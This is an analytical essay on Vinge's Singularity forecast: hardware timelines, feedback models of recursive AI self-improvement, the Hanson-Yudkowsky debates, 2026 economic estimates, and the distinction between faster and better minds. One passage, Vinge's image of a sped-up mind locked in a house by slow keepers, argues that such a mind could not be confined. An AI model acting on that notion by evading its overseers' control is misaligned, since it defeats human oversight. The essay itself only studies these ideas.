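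Vinge wrote that the three routes other than biology depend "in large part" on better hardware. The *Whole Earth Review* version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), omits "in large part". In notes he added to the essay in 2003, Vinge wrote that biology depends on hardware too, "although in an indirect way" (Vinge, 2013, *Technological Singularity*). He did not explain the link, but biologists presumably need powerful computers to analyse genes and model the brain.

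Vinge counted the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. This reasoning holds if the routes can fail separately. If each of the four had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 76%. But if they all depended on overcoming the same obstacle, and so succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be only 30%. Vinge could date the routes better by tying them to one hardware trend, but the more closely he tied them to it, the less their number added to his case.

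The date also fits some routes to the Singularity better than others. Vinge's estimates of computing power are all about matching a brain, which matters most for the awakened computer, since a person with a good interface already has a brain. He thought the Internet, as a tool combining people and machines, was developing fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else, but he never estimated how much computing power this would take.

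### Why he named the years

In March 1993, Vinge believed that people would create superhuman intelligence "during the next thirty years", or by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him privately that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. Good's guess, for example, had moved from 1978 to the early 1990s. Such a forecast never fails if each new forecaster restarts the count. To avoid a "relative-time ambiguity", Vinge said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. In the 2003 notes he still thought this range reasonable.

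Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 made the forecast checkable, but only loosely. He did not say how surprised he would be if the event fell outside it, so nobody can turn his words into a probability. The range ends seven years after his thirty-year deadline, and elsewhere in the essay he speaks of the event as twenty years away, which would be 2013. He does not explain why he chose 2005 and 2030, but he may have based them on Moravec's ten to forty years, which run from 2002 to 2032 if counted from 1992.

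### How far computers were from the brain

In his own paper for the symposium, which NASA printed alongside Vinge's, Moravec explained how he estimated the brain's computing power. He started with the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. Its four layers of nerve cells detect edges and motion, and robot vision programs do a similar job. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations per second, the power of a Cray 2 supercomputer, to do this as fast as a retina. He extrapolated that a whole brain would take ten trillion calculations per second, or ten thousand Cray 2s.

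The extrapolation is the weak point because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina. Moravec also said the figure covered only what the nervous system does very efficiently, such as seeing and moving. He thought the average computer of 1993 was a million times less capable than people at these tasks, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times better at arithmetic.

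Moravec wrote that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, and that work already under way in laboratories could sustain this rate for at least several more decades. Vinge does not discuss in his essay what would sustain the improvement, so Moravec's claim is the closest the volume comes to a supporting argument. At Moravec's rate, closing a millionfold gap would take forty years.

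Vinge also cited an August 1992 workshop, "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", held by the Thinking Machines Corporation. The company's Connection Machine of 1986 had 65,536 processors, and Tamiko Thiel, an artist who helped design it, describes it and its successor as the first commercial supercomputers built expressly for AI. Vinge noted that the workshop's participants were not neutral. They generally agreed that a mind need not be biological and that algorithms are central to having one, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does.

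A minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were at most a thousand times less powerful than the brain. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more than most people believed, citing work such as a model by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues in which the protein scaffolding inside each neuron also processes information. If this minority was right, computers might be as much as ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

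Vinge, who credits the account to a personal communication from Kurt Thearling, does not say how many people held each view. Nor does he give a doubling time for hardware. Eighteen months is a figure that people often quote for computing power, while Moravec's thousandfold in twenty years works out at a doubling every two years. The time to parity is the number of doublings that the gap contains, multiplied by the length of one doubling:

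| Gap in 1992 | Doublings needed | At 18 months each | At two years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 10 | 15 years (2007) | 20 years (2012) |
| Ten-billionfold | 33 | 50 years (2042) | 66 years (2058) |

At the faster rate, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's power moves the date by only about five years. The two minorities differed by a factor of ten million, so their dates are only 35 years apart. This tolerance for error is the best feature of Vinge's argument, because it let him name a range of years although nobody knew how much computing a brain does. The optimists' date of 2007 also lies well within the majority's range, so only those who believed neurons were complex gave him reason to doubt 2030.

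The same arithmetic works only if the doubling continues without a long pause. Vinge had a few decades of steady improvement to go on, which is some evidence that it would continue in the near future, but he gave no physical or economic reason why it should last. In his 2005 talk, he openly presented the premise as an assumption, under the heading "If this goes on ...".

### From hardware to a mind

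Vinge did not think that a computer as powerful as a brain would automatically be intelligent. He expected the software to take "lots of false starts and experimentation". If so, self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

Hardware faster than the brain would help researchers by shortening each experiment. Suppose a program had to learn for twenty years, as a person does, before anyone could tell whether its design worked. On hardware that only just matched the brain, researchers could try very few designs in a career. On hardware a hundred times faster, each trial would take about ten weeks. If speed doubled every eighteen months, such hardware would arrive ten years after hardware that matched the brain.

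On the majority's view, parity would come between 2002 and 2032, and Vinge expected awakened computers to come later than parity. Yet his range for the Singularity ends in 2030, two years before the last date for parity. A ten-year delay would still fit if parity came in the first half of the period, but not if it came near the end. The range could also hold if people working closely with computers reached the Singularity first, without needing parity. Vinge thought this was probably the easier way, but he did not use it to defend his dates.

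Moravec, whose figures Vinge was using, expected slower progress on software. Of the two existing approaches he described, copying the nervous system directly was very slow because examining a working brain is tedious, and conventional AI had imitated perhaps a millionth of what was needed. He put more hope in robots that would gain abilities a few at a time, much as animals had. He expected robots that learn like a small mammal between 2010 and 2020, robots that may be as smart as monkeys in the 2020s, and robots that also reason in the 2030s. Notes from his discussion session predict that machines will overtake their makers between 2030 and 2050, and equate this with Vinge's Singularity. The two keynote speakers agreed on the hardware, but their date ranges for superhuman machines overlapped only at 2030.

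### How it might never happen

Vinge also tried to imagine the signs people would see if the Singularity were not going to happen. He began with two well-known critics of thinking machines. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a person could answer questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding any Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human thought is not purely computation and depends on physics that nobody yet understands.

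Vinge called these arguments "widely respected" but did not answer them in the essay, apart from noting in his list of sources that one reprint of Searle's paper comes with an "excellent critique". Damien Broderick reports Vinge's reply to Penrose in *Excerpts from The Spike*. Vinge replied that Penrose does not claim the process inside neurons is mystical, so engineers could learn to use it, though the research might take extra decades. By this reasoning, Penrose's argument would undermine Vinge's dates but would not rule out the singularity.

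Searle's argument is a weaker objection than Vinge allowed. It concerns whether a machine understands anything, and a machine without understanding might still design better machines than any engineer can. Such a machine would not be "awake", but its effect on history could be much the same. Vinge writes that if either critic were right "we might never see a Singularity", yet neither argument rules out his routes that build on human brains, which can already think.

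The possibility of complex neurons worried Vinge because he thought it could slow hardware progress. On the table's figures, even a ten-billionfold gap would close by the 2040s or 2050s, but he thought that with a gap that large the curve would not last that long. Engineers need ever better automation to cope with the complexity of new hardware. If computers stayed far below the brain, he reasoned, this automation would fail to keep up, and the hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. So the steady curve partly depended on the conclusion Vinge drew from it, because it could continue long enough only if machines were already taking over some of the designers' thinking.

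The result would be some very powerful computers that nobody could improve much further. Digital signal processing might be so good that it seemed analog, but nothing would ever "wake up." Vinge thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress. He compared it with the future in Gunther Stent's *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), whose subtitle is *A View of the End of Progress*. Stent had said that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break his projections, so the two forecasts disagree only on whether anyone would create it.

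In the 2003 notes, Vinge said that this part of the essay had missed the strongest objection, which is that people might build hardware powerful enough for a superhuman mind but never manage to organise it into one. This omission matters because Vinge had told readers to watch whether hardware performance curves levelled off in the early 2000s, which would have counted against his prediction. Continued growth would support only his assumption about hardware, since the curves would also have kept rising if people had ample computing power but didn't know how to use it.

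## Why would progress run away once superhuman minds exist?

The four routes lead only to the first superhuman mind. To conclude that the human era would end shortly afterwards, Vinge also needed an argument about how fast events would move from then on, and he based it on evolution.

Natural selection solves problems slowly. For a species to evolve thicker fur, some members have to be born with it, survive the winter more often and pass the trait on over many generations. As Vinge put it, "the world acts as its own simulator". People can test ideas in their heads. Someone who imagines wearing a bearskin can work out in an afternoon that it would slip off unless tied at the waist. Vinge thought that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Computers would run such "what if's" much faster again, and he concluded that the change would be as great as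 the one that separated humans from the lower animals.

The analogy is a good reason to expect a jump in speed, though Vinge's only figure describes the jump that has already happened. Simulation helps most where the simulator knows the rules. A program can examine billions of chess positions because the rules of chess are short and complete. To predict how a new drug affects the liver, a program would need an accurate model of the liver, which biologists would have to build from slow experiments on real tissue.

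Progress would run away only if each new kind of mind produced the next one in less time than its predecessor took. If machines thought a thousand times faster than people and then stayed at that speed, history would speed up only once. Vinge made the runaway a separate claim, writing that there "seems no reason" why progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". This is Good's intelligence explosion, which Vinge extended to minds of any origin. The evolutionary record fits it loosely, since life took billions of years to produce people and people took far less time to produce computers, but two intervals are weak evidence of a trend. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge said he imagined one or two further phases after that, but called this "a frail and indefensible conjecture".

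### Hard and soft takeoff

In the essay, Vinge expected the post-human era to be under way "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman mind appeared. In what he later called a hard takeoff, as in "Blood Music", the transition to superhuman intelligence takes perhaps less than 100 hours. In what he called a soft takeoff, it takes anywhere from years to a century, and Vinge noted in his 2005 talk that people might still disagree about when it began and ended.

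Vinge thought a hard takeoff might start like an avalanche or an earthquake, leaving people no time for rational planning. In 1998 he wrote that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one, but he expected the transition to be superfast.

That September he ranked the possibilities in an email discussion with Hal Finney, Robin Hanson and others (1998), adding that it was "really foolish" to bet. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff arising from large numbers of small networked computers. The second most likely was that no Singularity would happen, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle takeoff in which society and its machines grow into a single organism, as in Gregory Stock's book *Metaman* (1993).

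The first two outcomes on this list are opposites, but the same person can find both plausible. In a simple calculation, a modest change in one number can turn a runaway into a slowdown.

### A model of the feedback

Suppose a group of researchers, human or artificial, works on raising its own ability, meaning the amount of research it can do in a year. The first doubling takes two years. If each later doubling needs the same amount of work, the second takes one year, because the researchers are now twice as able, and the third takes six months. The total time, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., approaches four years. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take just under four years, and at the four-year mark ability in this model becomes infinite.

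The doubtful assumption is that every doubling of the researchers' ability needs the same amount of work. If each doubling instead needs d times as much work as the one before, it takes d/2 times as long, because the researchers are twice as able each time.

| d | First four doublings, in years | Time to a thousandfold gain | Long-run pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | just under 4 years | Infinite at 4 years |
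| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | about 7.5 years | Infinite at 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | Steady doubling |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | about 227 years | Ever slower doubling |

For any d below 2, the intervals shrink and add up to 4/(2 − d) years, which is 40 years if d is 1.9. The first five doublings would then take about nine years, compared with ten under steady doubling, so people living through them could easily miss that a runaway had begun.

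In every row of the table, including the last, better minds help create better minds, so this feedback alone does not determine whether progress runs away. A savings account also has feedback, because interest earns interest, but at a fixed rate the balance grows only exponentially.

Vinge's wording fits two different rows. An "exponential runaway", taken literally, is steady doubling, while a "still-shorter time scale" requires d below 2. His argument requires only many quick doublings before some limit makes further progress harder, not the infinity at four years.

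### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Moore's law

The four-year sum appears in a November 1996 argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Hanson on the email list of the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists. Hanson had written that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer to do it. In the model, this happens when d is above 2.

Yudkowsky (1996) replied that computer power doubles every two years, and that once computers do the research, it will double every two subjective years, or two years as the faster researchers experience them. Computer power would therefore become infinite four years after computer researchers reached human equivalence. He claimed that this "recursive Moore's Law" would outrun any task, however its difficulty scaled. But doubling every two subjective years means that d is 1, which was the point in dispute. Hanson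 (1996) answered the next day that computer power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show why the doubling time would stay at two subjective years.

Yudkowsky also wrote a longer version, in which computers reach human equivalence in about 2035. In 1998 Hanson organised *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the written exchange that led to the September emails. In one of them he called Yudkowsky's passage the closest he had seen to "a coherent argument for explosive economic growth", and he checked it against history. If the speed of hardware progress depended on the brainpower of all humanity, it should have tripled since 1930, as the population had, but it had not. If it depended on the number of people designing hardware, the doubling time should have shrunk as the industry grew. Hanson believed it had not shrunk in proportion, and asked whether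 anyone had figures.

His comparison is a stronger argument against adding researchers than against speeding them up, because doubling the number of engineers leads to some duplicated work and more time in meetings, while doubling their thinking speed does not.

Damien Sullivan, another participant, pointed out that the feedback loop already existed. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, so computers had been enhancing their designers for years. Yet progress had been only exponential, and he saw no reason why the next step would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". Hanson had similarly argued in his written commentary that computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the design work became harder at the same time. On this account, d has stayed close to 2.

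Yudkowsky then said that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument for it. He granted that it did not describe a plausible situation, and that nothing justified extending the doublings forever or assuming that artificial researchers would have the same abilities as human ones. He still thought the scenario too pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He guessed that the Singularity would come between an hour and a year after someone built an AI with superhuman scientific abilities, reasoning that positive feedback "vastly speeds things up". That is often true, but the last row of the table shows an exception, and he gave no evidence about d that would rule out that case. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject again online in late 2008.

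### Easy gains, economic growth and More's "Surge"

Hanson expected each improvement to be harder than the last because people make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of each further year of study eventually declines. Factory workers improve quickly at a new task and then more slowly. Average intelligence test scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady pace, even though each generation was better equipped than the last to improve its teaching.

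These cases all involve minds with a fixed biological design, and a machine that can rewrite its own design may not face the same decline. But they show that the ability to learn, or to learn how to learn, does not by itself produce acceleration.

Hanson's other objection came from the economics of growth. If faster or better minds make some kinds of work cheaper, output jumps to a higher level. An economy growing by 3% a year might jump by 20%, for example, and then go on growing by 3% a year. Growth speeds up permanently only if the improvements keep coming faster. Hanson accepted that growth rates might rise with the size of the world economy. But this would have been happening for thousands of years, so it gave no reason to expect anything faster than the historical trend.

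Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, accepted that explosive growth was possible and described two modes of growth. In the familiar slow mode, people stop investing when the returns no longer reward them enough for waiting. In the fast mode, only the world's total wealth limits investment. He thought historical trends pointed to a switch to the fast mode in roughly another century and a half, more than a hundred years after Vinge's latest date.

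Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, was sure that people would someday build a human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would then follow quickly and almost automatically. He argued that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to raise human intelligence to a new level. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and its speed would not help much without better ideas about intelligence. A large community of people can already make up for slow thinking by dividing the work.

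Max More also doubted that a superintelligence would change everything within hours, days or a few weeks, because it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations to alter the physical world. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected a "Surge", in which progress accelerates impressively over years or decades without a sudden break.

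Vinge answered both men mainly with the evolutionary analogy. He called extreme speed "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. Hanson responded that most people would accept that superhuman minds might transform the world over a billion years, but Vinge was claiming they would do it within a few years. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors that produce it get faster. He said history counted against this, because progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and had accelerated little during a century in which computers became vastly faster.

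Finney, a programmer, defended Vinge. He thought computers might have been too weak to matter so far, and that once their total power was millions of times that of all human brains, problem-solving might improve by a similar factor. Hanson replied that at current rates even this would mean a doubling perhaps every two years, which might not be as fast as Vinge had in mind. An economy doubling every two years would grow about 41% a year, faster than any large economy has grown, so part of the dispute was over what counts as a runaway.

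Vinge also described how he might be wrong. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why nobody had even built a machine equal to a human. The analyst's explanation might be "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If ten doublings of hardware power gave ten units of effectiveness, reaching twenty units would take ten more doublings, a further thousandfold gain, and going from twenty to forty would take another millionfold gain. Vinge did not claim that this law was true, but it is an extreme version of Hanson's point that later gains are harder to achieve.

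By mid-September 1998 Vinge had reduced his position to two points, neither of them about speed. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the progress that followed would be harder for people to understand than past progress. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about the speed of change and was unwilling to defend them. In the essay, though, Vinge had called the "intellectual runaway" the "essence of the Singularity", so he had now removed the essay's least supported claim from the definition.

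### Estimates from 2026

Economists have since tried to supply the figures that Hanson asked for. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed. Their answer depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when the technology gets 1% better. Growth accelerates if that figure is above 1%, is exponential if it is exactly 1%, and slows if it is lower.

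This is the same threshold as d = 2 in the table. When the elasticity is 1, a technology that is twice as good improves twice as fast, but its next doubling is also twice as large a step, so each doubling takes the same time. Yudkowsky's case, where d is 1, requires an elasticity of 2, while a d of 3 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.4.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that found elasticities well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady progress in these industries has required ever more research effort. Semiconductors were Yudkowsky's example, and this evidence suggests that Moore's law lasted only because the industry kept adding to its research, much as Hanson had suspected. Studies of software and of AI algorithms also found that improvements do not speed up further improvements enough on their own to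 make progress run away.

AI research has an additional loop: better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can help find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its two links, and it adds to the elasticity from the older kind of progress. As an invented example, suppose the older elasticity is 0.4, a 1% gain in algorithms raises AI capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.7%. The loop then adds 0.35, for a total of 0.75, and progress slows down. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, the loop would add 0.7, and the total of 1.1 would be enough for a runaway.

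The economists measured AI capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They calculated that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and test software. The gain has been rising recently. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

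Past progress is hard to interpret because other inputs, such as computing, were growing too. The training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. But according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms have depended in the past on this growth in computing, which shortages of power or capital could slow.

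Their account includes More's point about waiting for experiments as a bottleneck. If AI did nine tenths of the work of research instantly and people still did the last tenth at the old speed, research would go only ten times faster, however capable the AI became. Data and the computing needed for experiments could limit progress in the same way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes the delay before an improvement in AI speeds up research. In the table's first row, adding a fixed delay of six months to every doubling means that growth no longer reaches infinity in a finite time. The intervals shrink towards six months but never below, and a thousandfold gain takes about nine years.

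The strength of the feedback may also change over time. If d is 1 for the first five doublings and 3 after that, the first five take just under four years and the next seven take about six more. After ten years, ability has risen about four thousandfold, compared with 32-fold under steady doubling, even though progress has been slowing for most of that time. A temporary runaway like this would be enough for much of what Vinge predicted, without ability ever becoming infinite.

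Accelerating AI progress would still have to reach the rest of the world, which was More's other doubt. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and think it possible that only the narrow ones would accelerate. They also think political and regulatory limits could slow deployment substantially even if their technical condition were met.

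## What is the difference between a faster mind and a better one?

Yudkowsky's four-year sum described researchers whose thinking only gets faster. In his essay, Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs much faster than a human one, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed only the weak one, and that people would make better guesses about the post-human era by thinking about the strong one.

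### A million times faster

Vinge argues against confining a faster mind by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about 2,700 years of thought in one outside day, and a visitor's ten-second greeting would seem to last nearly four months.

Vinge offered the million-fold speedup only as an illustration, but electronic parts are easily fast enough for it. *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, puts them at about ten million times the speed of neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to one of its chapters. But the brain makes up for its slow neurons by using billions of them at once, so a computer that only matched its total processing power would run a human mind at ordinary speed. Running it a million times faster would require a million times the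 processing power, or about twenty more doublings. On the hardware trend Vinge relied on, those doublings would take thirty to forty years after computers matched the brain, unless someone found a program that did the brain's work with much less computing.

| Speed-up | Thought in one outside day | Outside time for a year of thought | Outside time for 3,000 years of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 days | 3.7 days | 30 years |
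| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 8.8 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 32 seconds | 26 hours |

Vinge wrote that a weakly superhuman mind "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". A later passage on immortality suggests why. Vinge wrote that a mind whose capacity never grows would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. It would have had every thought it could. At a millionfold speed-up, a few thousand years pass in a day or two and three weeks hold about 57,000 years, so his "few weeks" was generous by his own standard. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge said he could imagine living even ten thousand years, which is less than four outside days at this speed, but that to live a million he would have to become something greater. In a 1997 email, Bostrom wrote that the problem of sensory contact with so slow a world would probably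 drive the person mad within a second, which is about twelve days of thought.

These are all guesses, since nobody has observed a human mind older than about 120 years. They also concern one mind that works alone and never changes. Human societies have lasted tens of thousands of years without running out of ideas, partly because new people keep arriving, and a community of fast minds could presumably renew itself in the same way. Vinge does not consider this possibility, or the possibility that the operator of a copied mind could stop it after a few decades of thought, keep its notes and restart it from an earlier recording.

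### The dog argument

Vinge illustrates the limits of speed by imagining a dog's mind running very fast. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asks. He expects the answer to be no, but adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

With that proviso, the argument shows that extra time does not give a mind a capacity it lacks. Speed can still lead to new insights, because people often solve in a year a problem they could not solve in an afternoon. To apply the argument to humans, Vinge must assume that human minds also lack something a better mind would have. This may be true, but facts about dogs cannot establish it.

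Hal Finney had defended a version of this premise on the Extropians' email list in June 1996. He argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they thought. He suggested testing this by giving an average person unlimited time on hard problems from the entrance tests of Mensa, a society for people with high IQ scores. The experiment would be useful, but somebody already knows the answers to such puzzles, and part of Einstein's achievement was seeing which question to ask.

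Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, challenged the argument using the universal Turing machine, an imaginary device that follows simple instructions on a long tape and can carry out any computation. He argued that any person of normal intelligence could do the same with enough scrap paper, time and patience. If a superintelligent mind is a computation, a fast enough person could therefore work through its program by hand. Bostrom then extended the point to dogs. He imagined training twenty poodles to press a paw in response to coloured lights, then copying their brains into a very powerful computer, where they would run up and down a virtual tape. Because bored dogs make mistakes, the majority would decide each step, and any dog in the minority would get a virtual electric shock.

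Yudkowsky replied within hours that the program would be the intelligent thing, whether a human, a dog or a computer carried it out. Bostrom agreed the next day that only the whole system would be superintelligent, not the individual dogs, and called his own message "rather silly".

The joke is still a fair test of the dog argument because it shows that a fast dog's limits don't restrict what it could compute under instruction. The poodles would never have invented the tape or written the program, though a person might have. Bostrom suggested that a universal recipe for intelligence could be simple enough to fit on the back of an envelope, and that nobody had found it because it would be too inefficient to use.

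In practice, efficiency separates a faster mind from a better one. Suppose a person who carries out one step of a calculation per second is sped up a million times. If a brain does ten trillion calculations per second, as Moravec estimates, this person would need about 317,000 years of thought, or nearly four months of outside time, to work through one second of another human mind's activity. By Vinge's reckoning, they would burn out long before finishing.

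A fast human, unlike a fast dog, could study minds and look for a clever way to rewire them. Weak superhumanity might lead to strong superhumanity this way, and the dog argument gives no reason to think otherwise.

### What a better mind might be like

Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be, but he named some features, including communication at variable bandwidths. The amount of information passing between minds each second could vary, and could rise far above what speech or writing carries. He also estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. At that rate the text of a 500-page book would arrive in about eight seconds, though understanding it could take longer.

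Vinge also imagined copying and merging pieces of a self, and a self-awareness that could grow or shrink to fit the problem. A short 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies to critics, describes how this might work. Very large organisms would form for a time to work on an extremely complex problem. They might then find it more efficient to split into smaller souls, perhaps no larger than a human one, for tasks that involved moving around or had poor communication links. Vinge knew this would unsettle the ordinary idea of a person.

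His other model was *The Society of Mind* (1985), in which the AI researcher Marvin Minsky explained a mind as many agents working together, none of them intelligent by itself. Vinge thought a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a society of this kind, but with some very competent members. By 1998 he found a modest version increasingly plausible. The self-aware part at the top might be hardly deeper than a human, while a far richer society beneath it supplied the ideas. From outside, such a creature would look much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

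Most of these features concern how minds are connected and organised. Vinge gives no example of a thought that only a strongly superhuman mind could have, and he could hardly have done so, for the reason Campbell gave when he refused the story. This leaves open whether he was describing a new kind of mind or a very well-run group. In the 1998 emails of Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan argued that companies were already superhuman. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and he noted that a chief executive's decisions rest on more thinking than one brain could do. He thought direct links between minds would make such groups much more efficient but would not change the type of process. Vinge recalled that an audience member at his 1982 panel thought the gentle, society-wide version of the Singularity had happened centuries earlier.

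Companies cannot do everything on Vinge's list, however. Their staff exchange ideas through speech and writing, and a firm that wants another engineer as good as its best has to find and train one. If skills could pass from one mind to another as easily as files, a group could grow without having to teach its new members. A large enough gain in efficiency could produce results that no existing organisation can match, even if Sullivan is right that the process would be familiar.

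### Fast insects and copied people

Several contributors to Hanson's 1998 discussion accepted that faster minds were coming but doubted that better ones would follow. Alexander Chislenko supposed that engineers could already imitate the intelligence of a small insect. If computers gained a million times the memory and speed over the next forty years, he wrote, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". Greater intelligence would need better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent unless they evolved automatically. He saw promise in automatic evolution but expected it to be slow in many cases, such as control systems for spacecraft. He also thought safety requirements would limit its use in nuclear power plants and heart transplants.

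Max More drew the same distinction but started from human ability. Once machines reached an overall human level, he thought, weak superhumanity would probably follow easily, because engineers would only have to speed up the processing. He doubted there would be a quick jump to strong superhumanity, since a fast human-like mind would still have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. He wrote that a few such minds would change the world very little, but millions working together would bring impressively swift improvements.

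Chislenko's insect example is a better warning about forecasts based on hardware than about minds in general. Insects cannot improve their own design, but More's millions of fast people would include many engineers who could improve theirs.

Vinge partly agreed with these critics. In an email to the same discussion, he considered uploads, which are copies of human brains that run on a computer. He liked the idea because it avoided most people's arguments that machine minds are impossible. But uploading "in its most conservative form", which changes only the clock rate, would give only weak superhumanity. The uploaded people "would not become much greater within themselves", and even immortality would not take them beyond the original blueprint, though they would still seem superhuman to everyone else.

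The word "conservative" matters because once a mind is a file, someone could also copy parts of it, merge them or add new ones. Vinge listed these features under strong superhumanity. He treated a faster copy and a better mind as different things, but the same technology could produce the first and then move towards the second.

### Chalmers and Bostrom

In *FAQ*, a draft answer for a list of questions about transhumanism, Bostrom (1998) adopted Vinge's distinction almost unchanged, including his example of a sped-up dog mind. He called a faster mind weak superintelligence and a better one strong superintelligence, but warned that the line between them might not be clear-cut.

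The philosopher David Chalmers drew the distinction more sharply in *The Singularity* (2010), where he assumes that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. He therefore separates a speed explosion, as in Yudkowsky's sum, from Good's intelligence explosion, and either could happen without the other. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had set out the idea of a speed explosion in 1985.

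In Chalmers's example, machines improve in both speed and intelligence. Each machine needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, which take just under four years of outside time, the machines are about a thousand times as fast as the first but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. Both speed and intelligence would become infinite at four years if the pattern continued, though Chalmers says physical law would stop it at some point.

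The intelligence explosion depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers that the thesis might fail, with a 10% gain leading to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If that happened from the start, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point. If speed meanwhile kept doubling, there would be a complete speed explosion with hardly any growth in intelligence. This would resemble the case of Chislenko's insects, except that the minds would be those of very clever people.

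Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He thinks machine learning is probably extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Copying brains is not obviously extendible, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a person is no more intelligent. He adds that copied brains on fast hardware, or in large groups, might still find an extendible method much sooner than ordinary people could.

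Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms. The speed form can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). The quality form is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). The collective form consists of many smaller intellects and improves when it gains members or organises them better.

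Bostrom changed his definition, and perhaps his mind, when he included collective superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he had written that companies and the scientific community were not superintelligences, since they are not intellects and do many things worse than one brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His 2014 definition includes groups in principle, but only ones that perform far better than any existing system across many fields, so Sullivan's companies would still not qualify.

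It is useful to separate the collective form from the speed form because more minds and faster minds help with different tasks. The reading group's guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching together would be only a little quicker than one. Groups do best when they can divide the work, and they lose time communicating. Vinge's strong superhumanity combines the quality and collective forms, since its minds are better partly because they can join together.

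### Forecasts and safety

Hardware trends make it easier to predict when a faster mind will arrive than when a better one will. If a program equals a human mind, each doubling of computing power doubles its speed, so the date of each speed-up can be predicted from the trend. A better mind would depend on new ideas about design, and no such trend predicts when someone will have them. This weakens Vinge's timetable for the kind of superhumanity he thought mattered most, unless fast minds speed up the search for a better design.

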